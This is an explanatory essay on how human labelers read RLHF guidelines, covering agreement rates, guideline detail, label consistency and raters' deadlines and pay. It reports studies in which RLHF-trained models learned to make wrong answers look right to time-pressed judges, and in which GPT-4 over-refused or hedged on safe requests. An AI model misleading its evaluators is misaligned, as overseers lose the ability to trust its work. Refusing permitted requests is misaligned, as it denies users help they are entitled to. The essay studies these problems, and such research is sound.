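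Some errors remained after revision. In a separate guideline for judging how models continue rude or violent sentences, OpenAI introduced continuity as a score from 0 to 2 but then described scores of 1, 4 and 7. Further on, it told labelers to rank outputs by toxicity when all of them were plausible, and defined "plausible" as a continuity score of 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, a 2 is close to "not at all plausible". The number is probably left over from an earlier scale, but a labeler who took it literally would apply the ranking rule to the wrong outputs.

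### One rule at a time

DeepMind broke the task into smaller questions for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 short rules, each meant to make sense on its own. Separate rules forbid threats, claims to have a body, and unnecessary repetition. A labeler saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. In another task, labelers picked the best of several responses.

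Sparrow must not give specific legal advice and should suggest a lawyer instead, though it may answer general questions about the law. Ana and Ben could still disagree about whether a deadline in the deposit email is specific legal advice, but they would no longer have to decide whether the email's usefulness makes up for giving that advice. They might not mark the incorrect 14-day limit as a violation, since the plausibility rule forbids things that are "obviously false" and 14 days sounds reasonable.

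DeepMind then combined the judgments in the reward it used to train Sparrow. Leaving out small deductions for length and a large one for bad formatting, the formula was:

reward = preference score + average of the rule scores.

To train Sparrow, DeepMind converted the reward models' scores for each rule to a common scale and averaged them. Every rule had the same weight, so a threat counted no more than needless repetition. With 23 rules, a one-unit drop on a single rule lowered the reward by 1/23. DeepMind applied this formula to every conversation, even when the stakes were high, whereas InstructGPT's labelers weighed criteria against each other case by case.

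Glaese and colleagues also tested how much the narrow wording mattered, using 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. In about half, labelers tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest, a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Labelers who worked from the general rule seemed less likely to think of financial advice, even though it was on their list. When other labelers rated all the conversations again, they agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule than about whether it had been harmful.

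The general rule's broad wording helped reveal harms that none of the specific rules covered, such as hazardous information, in at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted it. DeepMind said its list of rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

### Practice, chat rooms and feedback

Labelers in all four projects learned the task from more than the written text.

| Project | How the developer chose labelers | Help beyond the guideline |
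|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Kept those who were fast enough and agreed enough with the researchers | Paid practice with feedback, a chat room, office hours, occasional video calls |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Tested them on sensitive content, rankings and writing | A chat room for questions about edge cases |
| Anthropic, assistant (2022) | Spot-checked the quality and variety of their conversations | Daily contact on the messaging service Slack |
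| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | Recruited native English speakers in the UK with degrees, and tested comprehension | Five to ten practice tasks with explained answers |

The summary project relied on this help the most. Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers before drafting instructions for the rest. During practice, new labelers were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. Later, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and show them to labelers. They fired the lowest performers. Labelers who completed this process had learned what "essence" meant from dozens of explained cases as well as a one-line definition.

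As a check, the researchers also had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post. This exposed ambiguities that the labelers might have missed once they had read the post.

Comparison with an earlier project suggests that closer contact with labelers helped. According to Coyne, OpenAI explained a similar task to labelers in 2019 with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The resulting model wrote summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. After Stiennon and colleagues introduced closer contact, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. But the team had also started collecting labels in large batches instead of continuously, so closer contact may not explain all of the improvement.

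The researchers' own labels offer a stronger clue. They agreed with one another on at most about 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They had written the instructions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference. Discussion must have settled questions that the instructions left open, although some researchers may have given way to their colleagues.

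OpenAI screened labelers for InstructGPT before they started work. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs, wrote responses to delicate prompts, and said for which groups they felt able to recognize offensive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses. This favored people who already judged such material much as its researchers did.

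The screening doesn't seem to have mattered much for ordinary comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group, and its members agreed with one another at least as often. Screening may have made more difference on sensitive material, which was its main target.

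In a survey of InstructGPT's labelers, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do. This is useful evidence about morale and basic comprehension, but two labelers who interpreted the instructions differently could both have given that answer.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well, and they didn't select labelers for agreement with the company's researchers. They hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but when they began to vet their labelers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The data therefore largely reflected those 20 people's understanding of "helpful".

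Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular labelers on Slack. In one message, they suggested treating factual errors about vital matters as harmful, whereas a labeler might first think of toxic language or help with crimes. Coyne argues that these discussions diluted the labelers' own judgment with that of the researchers, though perhaps unavoidably.

Coyne classes the labelers for DeepMind's Sparrow as sources of evidence, because whether a rule was broken sounds like an objective question. But the practice tasks in DeepMind's tutorials taught labelers the researchers' answers, and DeepMind used ratings and preferences only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. This looks more like preparation for the extension role. The checks used examples with clear answers, so they were better at catching careless labelers than at settling borderline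 cases.

These projects didn't vary the written guideline and the support for labelers independently, so we can't tell how much of the meaning lay outside the text. DeepMind's experiment shows that wording alone can change what labelers notice and how often they agree. For trade-offs between criteria, however, the summary project relied on practice and feedback to teach labelers how much weight to give each one, and the InstructGPT guideline ended with an instruction to use their best judgment. A developer who gives an AI judge only the written guideline leaves out the researchers' answers in the chat room, from which Ana and Ben might have learned which email to choose.

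## Did labelers read the instructions as their authors meant them?

The researchers who wrote the early guidelines sometimes labeled the same items as their labelers. How often the two groups agreed is the closest available measure of whether labelers read a guideline as its authors meant it. Agreement could not be perfect, because the authors often disagreed among themselves, and when they did, no labeler could agree with all of them.

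### Agreement in the early projects

OpenAI's first experiments with preference labels for text produced some of the lowest agreement rates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose among four GPT-2 outputs. In the sentiment task, labelers read a passage from a book and picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. In the summary task, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. To check the labels, the researchers sampled 100 items that five labelers had answered, and two of the paper's authors labeled each one.

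The table lists these rates alongside those of the later projects, with Cohen's kappa in parentheses. The rate expected by chance is 25% for a choice among four outputs and 50% for a choice between two.

| Project | Chance | Researcher and labeler | Two labelers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sentiment (2019) | 25% | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 62% (0.49) |
| OpenAI, summaries (2019) | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 61% (0.48) |
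| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 50% | 77% (0.54) | 72% (0.44) | 73% (0.46) |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 50% | – | 72.6% (0.45) | – |
| Anthropic, assistant (2022) | 50% | about 63% (0.26) | – | – |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and labelers, but a table in its appendix gives them as the rates between pairs of labelers. The table here follows the appendix, which lists every pairing with a margin of error.

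The raw percentages are misleading to compare because the tasks offered different numbers of options. Agreement of 61% among four options and 73% between two options give nearly the same kappa, so OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about as well in 2019 as in 2020. The labelers' agreement with the researchers did improve, from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.54 on summaries of Reddit posts. By kappa, Anthropic's 63% and the 44% from OpenAI's sentiment task are about equally close to chance.

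Bai and colleagues at Anthropic considered the 63% agreement between labelers and researchers poor. But they had left much of the interpretation to labelers, so they had invited some of the disagreement.

Agreement also depends on which outputs people compare. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied summaries from the same trained model. The most proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 85% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and a human-written one. The 77% in the table comes from pairs of summaries by one small model and excludes pairs on which the labeler or the researcher had no preference. The estimated rate across all the training labels was 73%. Some of the gap between OpenAI's rates and Anthropic's could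 therefore come from the outputs compared rather than from the labelers.

The InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call both rates quite high for such a complex task and compare them with the 73% agreement between researchers in the summary project, but neither rate measures how closely labelers followed OpenAI's intent.

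A later paper from outside these companies, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), gives a similar figure, about 70%, for the consistency between human labelers' scores and those of domain experts. This can't be converted into a kappa without the number of possible scores.

Researchers also watched for changes in how the same labelers applied a guideline over time. In an early version of the 2019 project, labelers scored outputs from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as labelers got used to the improving model. Two good labelers also often used different parts of the scale, so Ziegler and colleagues switched to choices among outputs. The 2020 team included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary in most batches and tracked how often labelers preferred one kind. That share stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence against drift, although labelers could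 change their criteria without changing this share.

### A shared reading that wasn't the authors'

In the 2019 sentiment task, labelers agreed with the authors more often than with one another, but the reverse was true in the summary task.

If labelers judged as the authors did on a fraction f of the items and clicked at random on the rest, their agreement with the authors would exceed chance by f times as much as the authors' agreement with each other does. Their agreement with one another would exceed chance by f² times as much. For sentiment, the authors agreed with each other 37 points more often than chance, and labelers agreed with the authors 19 points more often than chance, so f is about 0.51. Two labelers should then agree about 35% of the time (25% by chance, plus 0.51² × 37). They actually agreed 38% of the time, so random clicking is nearly enough to explain the sentiment labels.

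The same calculation fails for summaries, where f is 0.36. That predicts two labelers would agree 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. The author–labeler agreement rate has a margin of error of 5 points, but even if the true rate were two margins higher, at 48%, the predicted agreement between labelers would be only 40%. Labelers must have shared a way of judging summaries that the authors did not share.

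Labelers who judged this way probably favored copied text. The model trained on their labels copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts, which worried the researchers. The researchers concluded that labelers had not evaluated the quality they wanted the model to learn.

Whether labelers misread the guideline depends on why they liked copied sentences. They were supposed to penalize information that wasn't in the post, and the guideline didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are seldom false. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. A labeler who chose a copied summary for its accuracy was following the guideline, and the fault lay in what it left out. But Ziegler and colleagues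 suspected that some labelers simply looked for copied sentences because this was quick, and so used copying as a stand-in for accuracy. The researchers also argued that the accuracy rule couldn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to human summaries. That is less certain than they suggest, because people who summarize their own posts may add facts that aren't in the post, which labelers were supposed to penalize.

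Labelers in the 2020 project, like those in 2019, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary of it. This time the researchers looked at the cases themselves and generally agreed with the labelers. So for news articles, part of what had looked like a misreading of the instructions in 2019 was probably a fair judgment of weak human summaries.

The results for Reddit posts were different. The 2019 labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, whereas summaries made by simple copying did badly with the better-trained labelers of 2020. This supports the view that the earlier labelers judged Reddit summaries by a standard the researchers didn't share. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 team also filtered its posts for quality and kept only those with human summaries of a certain length.

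### What the researchers' 95% can mean

The researchers in the 2020 study agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% of others. This suggests that discussion conveyed a good deal that the text didn't, but it doesn't show why they came to agree. A comparison has only two outcomes, so a disagreement ends as soon as one person gives way. If two researchers would have agreed on 73% of the pairs alone and agreed on 95% after talking, they settled 22 of every 27 disagreements. The figure would be the same if they had worked out what "essence" required in each case, if the junior researcher had deferred to the senior one, or if both had grown tired of arguing. Stiennon and colleagues mention the 95% in a single clause and don't report the number of comparisons, how the researchers chose them, or whether anyone recorded a label before the discussion.

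The choice of cases could have raised or lowered the figure. Researchers tend to discuss the pairs that puzzle them, and if they did so here, discussion raised agreement by more than the difference between 73% and 95% suggests. If they mainly discussed clear examples while preparing training material for labelers, agreement on many of these pairs would have been high without discussion.

A simple experiment could test whether discussion leads two researchers to the same understanding of the criteria or just leads one to defer to the other. They would discuss one set of comparisons and then label a fresh set without talking. Their agreement on the fresh set should be higher than before the discussion if they had settled what the criteria mean, and about the same as before if one had merely given way.

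The labelers' own results come close to such a test. After practicing with the researchers' feedback, they judged other summaries on their own and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They couldn't have been deferring to the researchers' answers at the time, because they didn't see them. But OpenAI selected labelers who agreed with the researchers, which can explain some of this result. Someone who already judged summaries much as the researchers did would have passed without learning anything from the feedback.

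Imitation may also explain part of the 77%. A labeler who sees dozens of the researchers' choices can learn to predict them without understanding the reasons. As long as new summaries resemble the old ones, a good imitator will give the same labels as someone who understood the guideline.

### Does a more detailed guideline help?

A natural remedy for incomplete instructions is to write more detailed ones. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a model can behave in unwanted ways after RLHF if labelers' instructions were underspecified when the reward model data was collected. GPT-4 could still answer unsafe requests with undesirable content, such as advice on committing crimes, and it could be too cautious with safe requests, refusing them or hedging excessively.

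OpenAI was in a good position to make this diagnosis of its own product, but it didn't report an experiment in which only the instructions changed. A few academic studies did vary what labelers read, though on tasks other than comparing chatbot answers.

Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of Written Instructions on Assessor Agreement*, used documents from the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise in finding evidence for lawsuits. Two people judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, using only a general description of the topic for some documents and detailed guidelines for others. The detailed guidelines didn't significantly increase their agreement with each other or with the exercise's official judgments. With only two judges, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result still counts against the idea that most disagreement about relevance comes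 from brief instructions.

Guidelines had a large effect in a study of hate speech labeling. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which encourage labelers to give their own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply the author's view. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts.

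| What the group received | Agreement within the group (kappa) |
|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | About 0.2 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | About 0.2 or slightly lower |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | Nearly 0.8 |

The middle group got a prescriptive question and a definition, so its members knew they were supposed to apply someone else's criteria. They still agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. Agreement improved only when labelers also got detailed rules.

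The two studies can both be right. Hate speech contains recurring types of borderline case, such as a speaker using a slur about their own group, and an author can decide how to label each type and write a rule that any reader can apply. Whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit depends more on the particular document, so a longer description of the topic may settle fewer cases. The labelers for DeepMind's Sparrow agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, which fits the hate-speech result.

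Higher agreement is a benefit only if the author's rule is the right standard. Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset creators decide in advance whether they want one view applied consistently or a record of many views, because a guideline that serves one aim works against the other. This is close to Coyne's distinction between extension and evidence.

Detail can also change what labelers judge. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) collected labels for pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and for online comments. They wrote a rule for each kind of material, such as a dress code or an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Others saw the rule and judged whether the dog violated it.

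Participants reported forbidden features more often than they reported violations of the rule banning those features. In principle the answers should match, because a dog that looks aggressive violates a ban on aggressive-looking dogs. The average gap ranged from about 8% for clothing to about 20% for dogs. People seem to be more lenient when they know their answer amounts to a judgment against someone. Models trained on the factual labels therefore made harsher decisions than models trained on people's judgments of whether the rule was violated.

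This finding complicates an otherwise sensible way to make guidelines more precise, which is to replace a question like "Is this answer harmful?" with a checklist of facts, such as whether the answer names a drug, gives a quantity or mentions a weapon. Labelers would probably agree more about each item. But if the developer treated every tick as a violation, the labels would be stricter than the labelers' own judgment of harm, and perhaps stricter than the guideline's authors intended. A model trained on those labels might refuse too much, which is one of the faults OpenAI traced to overly vague instructions.

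Labelers can also copy the examples in a guideline too closely. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test language understanding with questions or other items written by crowdworkers. The sample items in the crowdworkers' instructions often followed a recognizable pattern, such as a recurring opening phrase. The crowdworkers reproduced these patterns, which became far too common in the finished datasets. Models trained on such data did worse on items without the patterns, so scores on the datasets overstated the models' ability.

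The study doesn't compare groups of people who received different examples, and it concerns writing, where imitation is easier than in rating. So it doesn't prove that labelers who compare chatbot answers pick up accidental features of a guideline's examples. But it identifies a plausible way for bias to enter even when labelers are careful. If every good answer in a guideline happens to be long, a labeler might reasonably conclude that its authors like long answers, and favor length when they didn't intend it.

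Ziegler and colleagues proposed changing the task instead of adding to the instructions. They noticed that a labeler may know whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete and still not know which of four flawed summaries is best. They found it hard to make such trade-offs consistently themselves. They suggested that labelers describe what is wrong with a summary or correct it. Two labelers who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real, which would also make careless work easier to detect. The researchers didn't test this proposal. A developer who trains on preference labels would still need someone to weigh the faults, so the disputed judgment would move from the labeler to the developer.

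### Do the labels record preferences at all?

A more radical criticism is that many labelers had no view to report, however well they understood the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on political scientists' work on "non-attitudes", answers that people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times and found that on several issues the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels are also non-attitudes and carry no information about values. They place other labels between non-attitudes and firm preferences, because people also form judgments on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

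In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The first labeler seems unlikely to have had a stable opinion of the reply. The second may have seen the answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another, so a guideline on whether to favor candor or neutrality might have helped.

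The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The classification depends on the researchers' opinion of which exchanges could give rise to a preference.

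A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. It has no repeated items, so the researchers looked for paraphrases instead. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. Such extremes were unusual. On three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. A single researcher decided what to expect of each pair, and other readers may not find the wordings equivalent.

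The paper's headline result is that leaving out inconsistent labelers reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Several things weaken it.

To measure the inconsistency behind this figure, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each labeler's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that labeler's ratings. They treat high variation as a sign of unstable preferences, but the measure isn't based on changed answers to the same question. If one privacy prompt asks how to protect a phone from thieves and another asks how to read an ex-partner's messages, a careful labeler might rate them 5 and 95 and look inconsistent. A labeler who paid attention only to the topic and rated every privacy prompt 70 would look very consistent.

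Labelers with low variation also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases labels toward leniency. Another possibility is that some people judge a request by its topic, which leads to stricter ratings, while others judge it by its details. Removing the people who judge by details would then replace one way of reading "harmful" with another.

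The size of the effect is also uncertain. To measure it, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five labelers and counted a prompt as harmful if the majority rated it above the midpoint. Their appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the labelers, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage adds the two counts together, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the procedure discards half of the labelers rather than a few extreme cases. Discarding a random half would also change some verdicts near the midpoint, but the researchers don't report how many.

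They acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering labelers by consistency improves a reward model. An older result gives some reason to doubt that it does. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labelers with poor agreement rates, their reward model didn't become more accurate, and most of their attempts to filter data made it worse. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still helped. These labelers had already passed a selection process and were judging summaries, so the result may not hold for an unscreened crowd rating moral questions.

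The opposing view is that labelers often split because more than one answer is valid. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts on local matters. Three participants saw each prompt with three AI-written responses and could accept any number of the responses. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A labeler who had to choose one date would have to reject an answer that is valid in its own context.

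For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had support from a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers that people find legitimate. The percentage alone is weak evidence that participants' values differ. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons participants gave for their ratings are better evidence, since some of them are coherent local or practical grounds for accepting a response that would have lost the vote.

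The finding also suggests that some split votes occur because labelers have to choose between answers they both accept. These votes would count as failures in an agreement rate, although they involve neither misreading nor conflicting values.

The scores for "Hello" support Ghafouri and colleagues on trivial exchanges, and the date of independence supports Chua and colleagues on questions with several legitimate answers. For a contested harm rating, Ghafouri and colleagues would have a developer check whether the labeler has a stable view, while Chua and colleagues would have the developer preserve the minority's answer. It makes sense to check first, because a minority answer that the same person gives again is a much better candidate for preservation than one that changes. Repeating some items for the same person, as Saravanan and colleagues also propose, would cost only 5% to 10% of the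 labeling budget by Ghafouri and colleagues' estimate.

Repeating questions can't reveal how a labeler understood the guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could still pass every consistency test. To find such differences, the researchers recommend statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups, and interviews in which 10 to 20 labelers explain how they understood the criteria and reached their judgments.

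## What did short deadlines, pay and missing expertise do to the labels?

OpenAI's early labelers could take hard cases to the researchers. Most people who rate search results and chatbot answers work for outside contractors, and the public knows about their working conditions mainly from leaked documents and workers' accounts. The documents are good evidence of what a company required, and workers can describe how those requirements worked in practice. But workers who talk to reporters or answer a union's survey may be unhappier than their colleagues.

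### Search raters' quotas, hours and pay

The earliest figures come from a blogger who read a raters' forum and concluded that raters earned $12 to $15 an hour and had to complete 30 ratings an hour. Search Engine Roundtable's *Who Are Google Quality Raters?* (2011) reported these figures, but the site hadn't verified them, and other raters had told it that some of the blogger's claims were wrong.

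In 2017, Ars Technica published an email in which Leapforce, a Google contractor, limited its U.S. raters to 26 hours a week from June 1. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Vendor Slashes Quality Raters Hours; Will It Impact Search Quality?* (2017) summarizes the story. The limit would cut a 40-hour week by 35%. Regular raters earned $13.50 an hour, while "preferred agents" with excellent scores could earn up to $17.40.

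By 2023, raters at another contractor, Appen, earned between $14 and $14.50 an hour and couldn't work more than 29 hours a week, according to an NPR story that KQED carried. The cap made them ineligible for health care and sick leave. Google replied that its suppliers manage all terms of employment, including pay.

These reports don't show that low pay made ratings less accurate, and a cap on hours might even reduce fatigue. Contractors' practice of tying pay to speed, which workers on chatbot projects describe in detail, is more worrying.

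### Three minutes for an answer from Bard

Google's contractors showed Bloomberg documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer from Bard (later renamed Gemini). At $14 an hour, three minutes of work costs 70 cents. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors who say they’re*, also quotes the guideline. Raters had to judge whether an answer was helpful, considering qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence, and make sure it contained no inaccurate or misleading information. But they were supposed to rely on what they already knew or a "quick web search", and didn't need to do a "rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

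In one of Google's examples, an answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guideline classed the error as minor. Another example was about evidence on the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Google had therefore asked for some of the haste. A rater who searched briefly and accepted a plausible answer as helpful had followed the guideline, not misread it. But developers could later misuse the label, because it doesn't record whether the rater verified the answer or just found it plausible.

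The rest of the Bloomberg story relies on workers' accounts. Six current contractors said that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year, and that they assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in those subjects. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters who took their time.

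Google disputed the claim about automatic flagging and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tone or presentation instead. If so, these raters didn't know which quality they were rating and had to guess which parts of the guideline mattered most. Raters told Bloomberg that they didn't know where their feedback went and could reach Google only through a comment box on each task.

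### GlobalLogic and the 97% target

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters for Google's AI products in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi was responsible for the raters' working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. SOMO, a Dutch research center, cites press reports from September 2025 of further firings among GlobalLogic workers who had been improving Gemini and Google's AI search features.

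In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned workers from using its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to distribute a survey. Fraizer also reports that content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, although they had to maintain 97% accuracy. In the early RLHF projects, labelers learned how to handle borderline cases partly by talking to each other, and a moderator who can't ask a colleague has to decide those cases alone.

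Neither Fraizer nor the workers explain how GlobalLogic calculates accuracy. Even OpenAI's researchers, working separately with the guideline they had written for summaries, fell well short of 97% agreement. A contractor could reach 97% by testing workers only on clear cases, but that score would be weak evidence of accuracy on difficult ones. If the test includes disputed cases, workers have a reason to predict the checker's answer instead of applying their own reading of the guideline.

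### What workers report about timers

The widest survey of U.S. data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so the survey's percentages describe these respondents, not the whole workforce.

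Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week.

Skipping a hard task may protect accuracy if the task then goes to someone with more time. If every rater has the same time limit, raters pass a hard task on until it reaches someone willing to rate it quickly. The least cautious raters would then label a disproportionate share of the hard tasks.

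One worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Someone who spent ten minutes on it would be paid for five, which cuts a wage of $14 an hour to an effective $7. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker received nothing. A worker who stopped to investigate a doubtful claim in the last few minutes could therefore lose the whole hour's pay.

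Crowdworkers in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) spent a median of 4.5 minutes a day on tasks that timed out before they could get paid. The typical loss was small, but this figure doesn't measure how much less careful other workers were in order to finish in time.

Reports from 2026 describe similar pressure on better-paid contractors. In October, a communications specialist said in bianet's *Humans in the machine* that an AI lab had sharply cut the time for each task and that she didn't get paid for tasks that ran over. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about guidelines that kept changing. In November, Salomons (2026) wrote in *digital boss* that his task went to someone else if he ran over the time limit. He called such limits a "crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy. Each report is one person's account, and neither names the company.

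Technology companies often reply that contractors set the conditions. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that SOMO's researchers argue the companies can still influence conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines. For example, a worker for a GlobalLogic subcontractor said in the union survey that the head of Google's rating projects told raters to get their times down or they would have no job, because the contract wasn't yet secure.

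### How a deadline changes the reading of a guideline

Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two 200-word answers about the usual dose of lisinopril. Under the guideline, the rater judges accuracy first, then completeness, then clarity. Reading both answers takes about 100 seconds at a typical 240 words a minute, and reading the question and filling in the form takes another 30. That leaves about 50 seconds to check every dose and warning, reread unclear passages and consult the guideline.

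No public study has recorded which steps production raters drop first. The table gives a likely order, assuming that raters first drop the checks that take longest.

| What the rater gives up | What replaces it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the doses and warnings | Memory, or whether the answer sounds plausible | Skipped check |
| Reading both answers to the end | Length, headings and the opening lines | Surface proxy |
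| Consulting the guideline about an unusual case | A personal rule of thumb | Gap-filling |
| Weighing all the criteria together | Whichever criterion was quickest to judge | Misweighting |

When time is short, raters give more weight to clarity, even though the guideline ranks it last, because they notice clarity while reading but have to search to check accuracy. They can also become inconsistent, since the same rater may look up a dose in a short answer and accept the same dose unchecked in a long one.

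### Why one experiment favors time limits and another doesn't

The strongest evidence that time limits can help comes from *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), in which Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They varied the time allowed and compared the answers with those of expert assessors. Time limits improved the judgments, which were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

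In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. After RLHF, the models weren't better at the tasks, but people approved their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

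Thirty seconds was enough in one experiment and ten minutes too little in the other because the judges had different work to do. A reader can often tell what a document is about from its title and a few paragraphs, and a crowdworker given more time may only get distracted. Verifying an answer about a 4,000-word passage may require reading much of it, and the whole passage takes about 17 minutes to read. A program can look right and pass a few simple tests but fail on cases that the judge had no time to try.

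The experiments also varied different things. Maddalena and colleagues changed the time limit and kept the documents the same. Wen and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after RLHF under the same time limits. Their result shows that RLHF made the answers more likely to mislead people with limited time, but not how many errors the time limits caused.

A simple calculation shows how the two results fit together. Let p be the share of items that a judge can check fully in the time allowed, and suppose that a full check always gives the right label. On the other items the judge relies on a surface proxy, which gives the right label with probability q. Then

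accuracy = p + (1 − p)q.

When labelers judge relevance, p (the share of answers they have time to check) may be close to 1 after 30 seconds, so extra time adds almost nothing. For chatbot answers, suppose that p is 0.4 and q (their accuracy on the answers they don't check) is 0.7, which makes overall accuracy 82%. If RLHF teaches the model to make wrong answers look right, q might fall to 0.5 and overall accuracy to 70%. If labelers had time to check 90% of the answers, the same fall in q would lower overall accuracy only from 97% to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a deadline that did little harm at the start of a project can do more harm after the model has trained on the labels.

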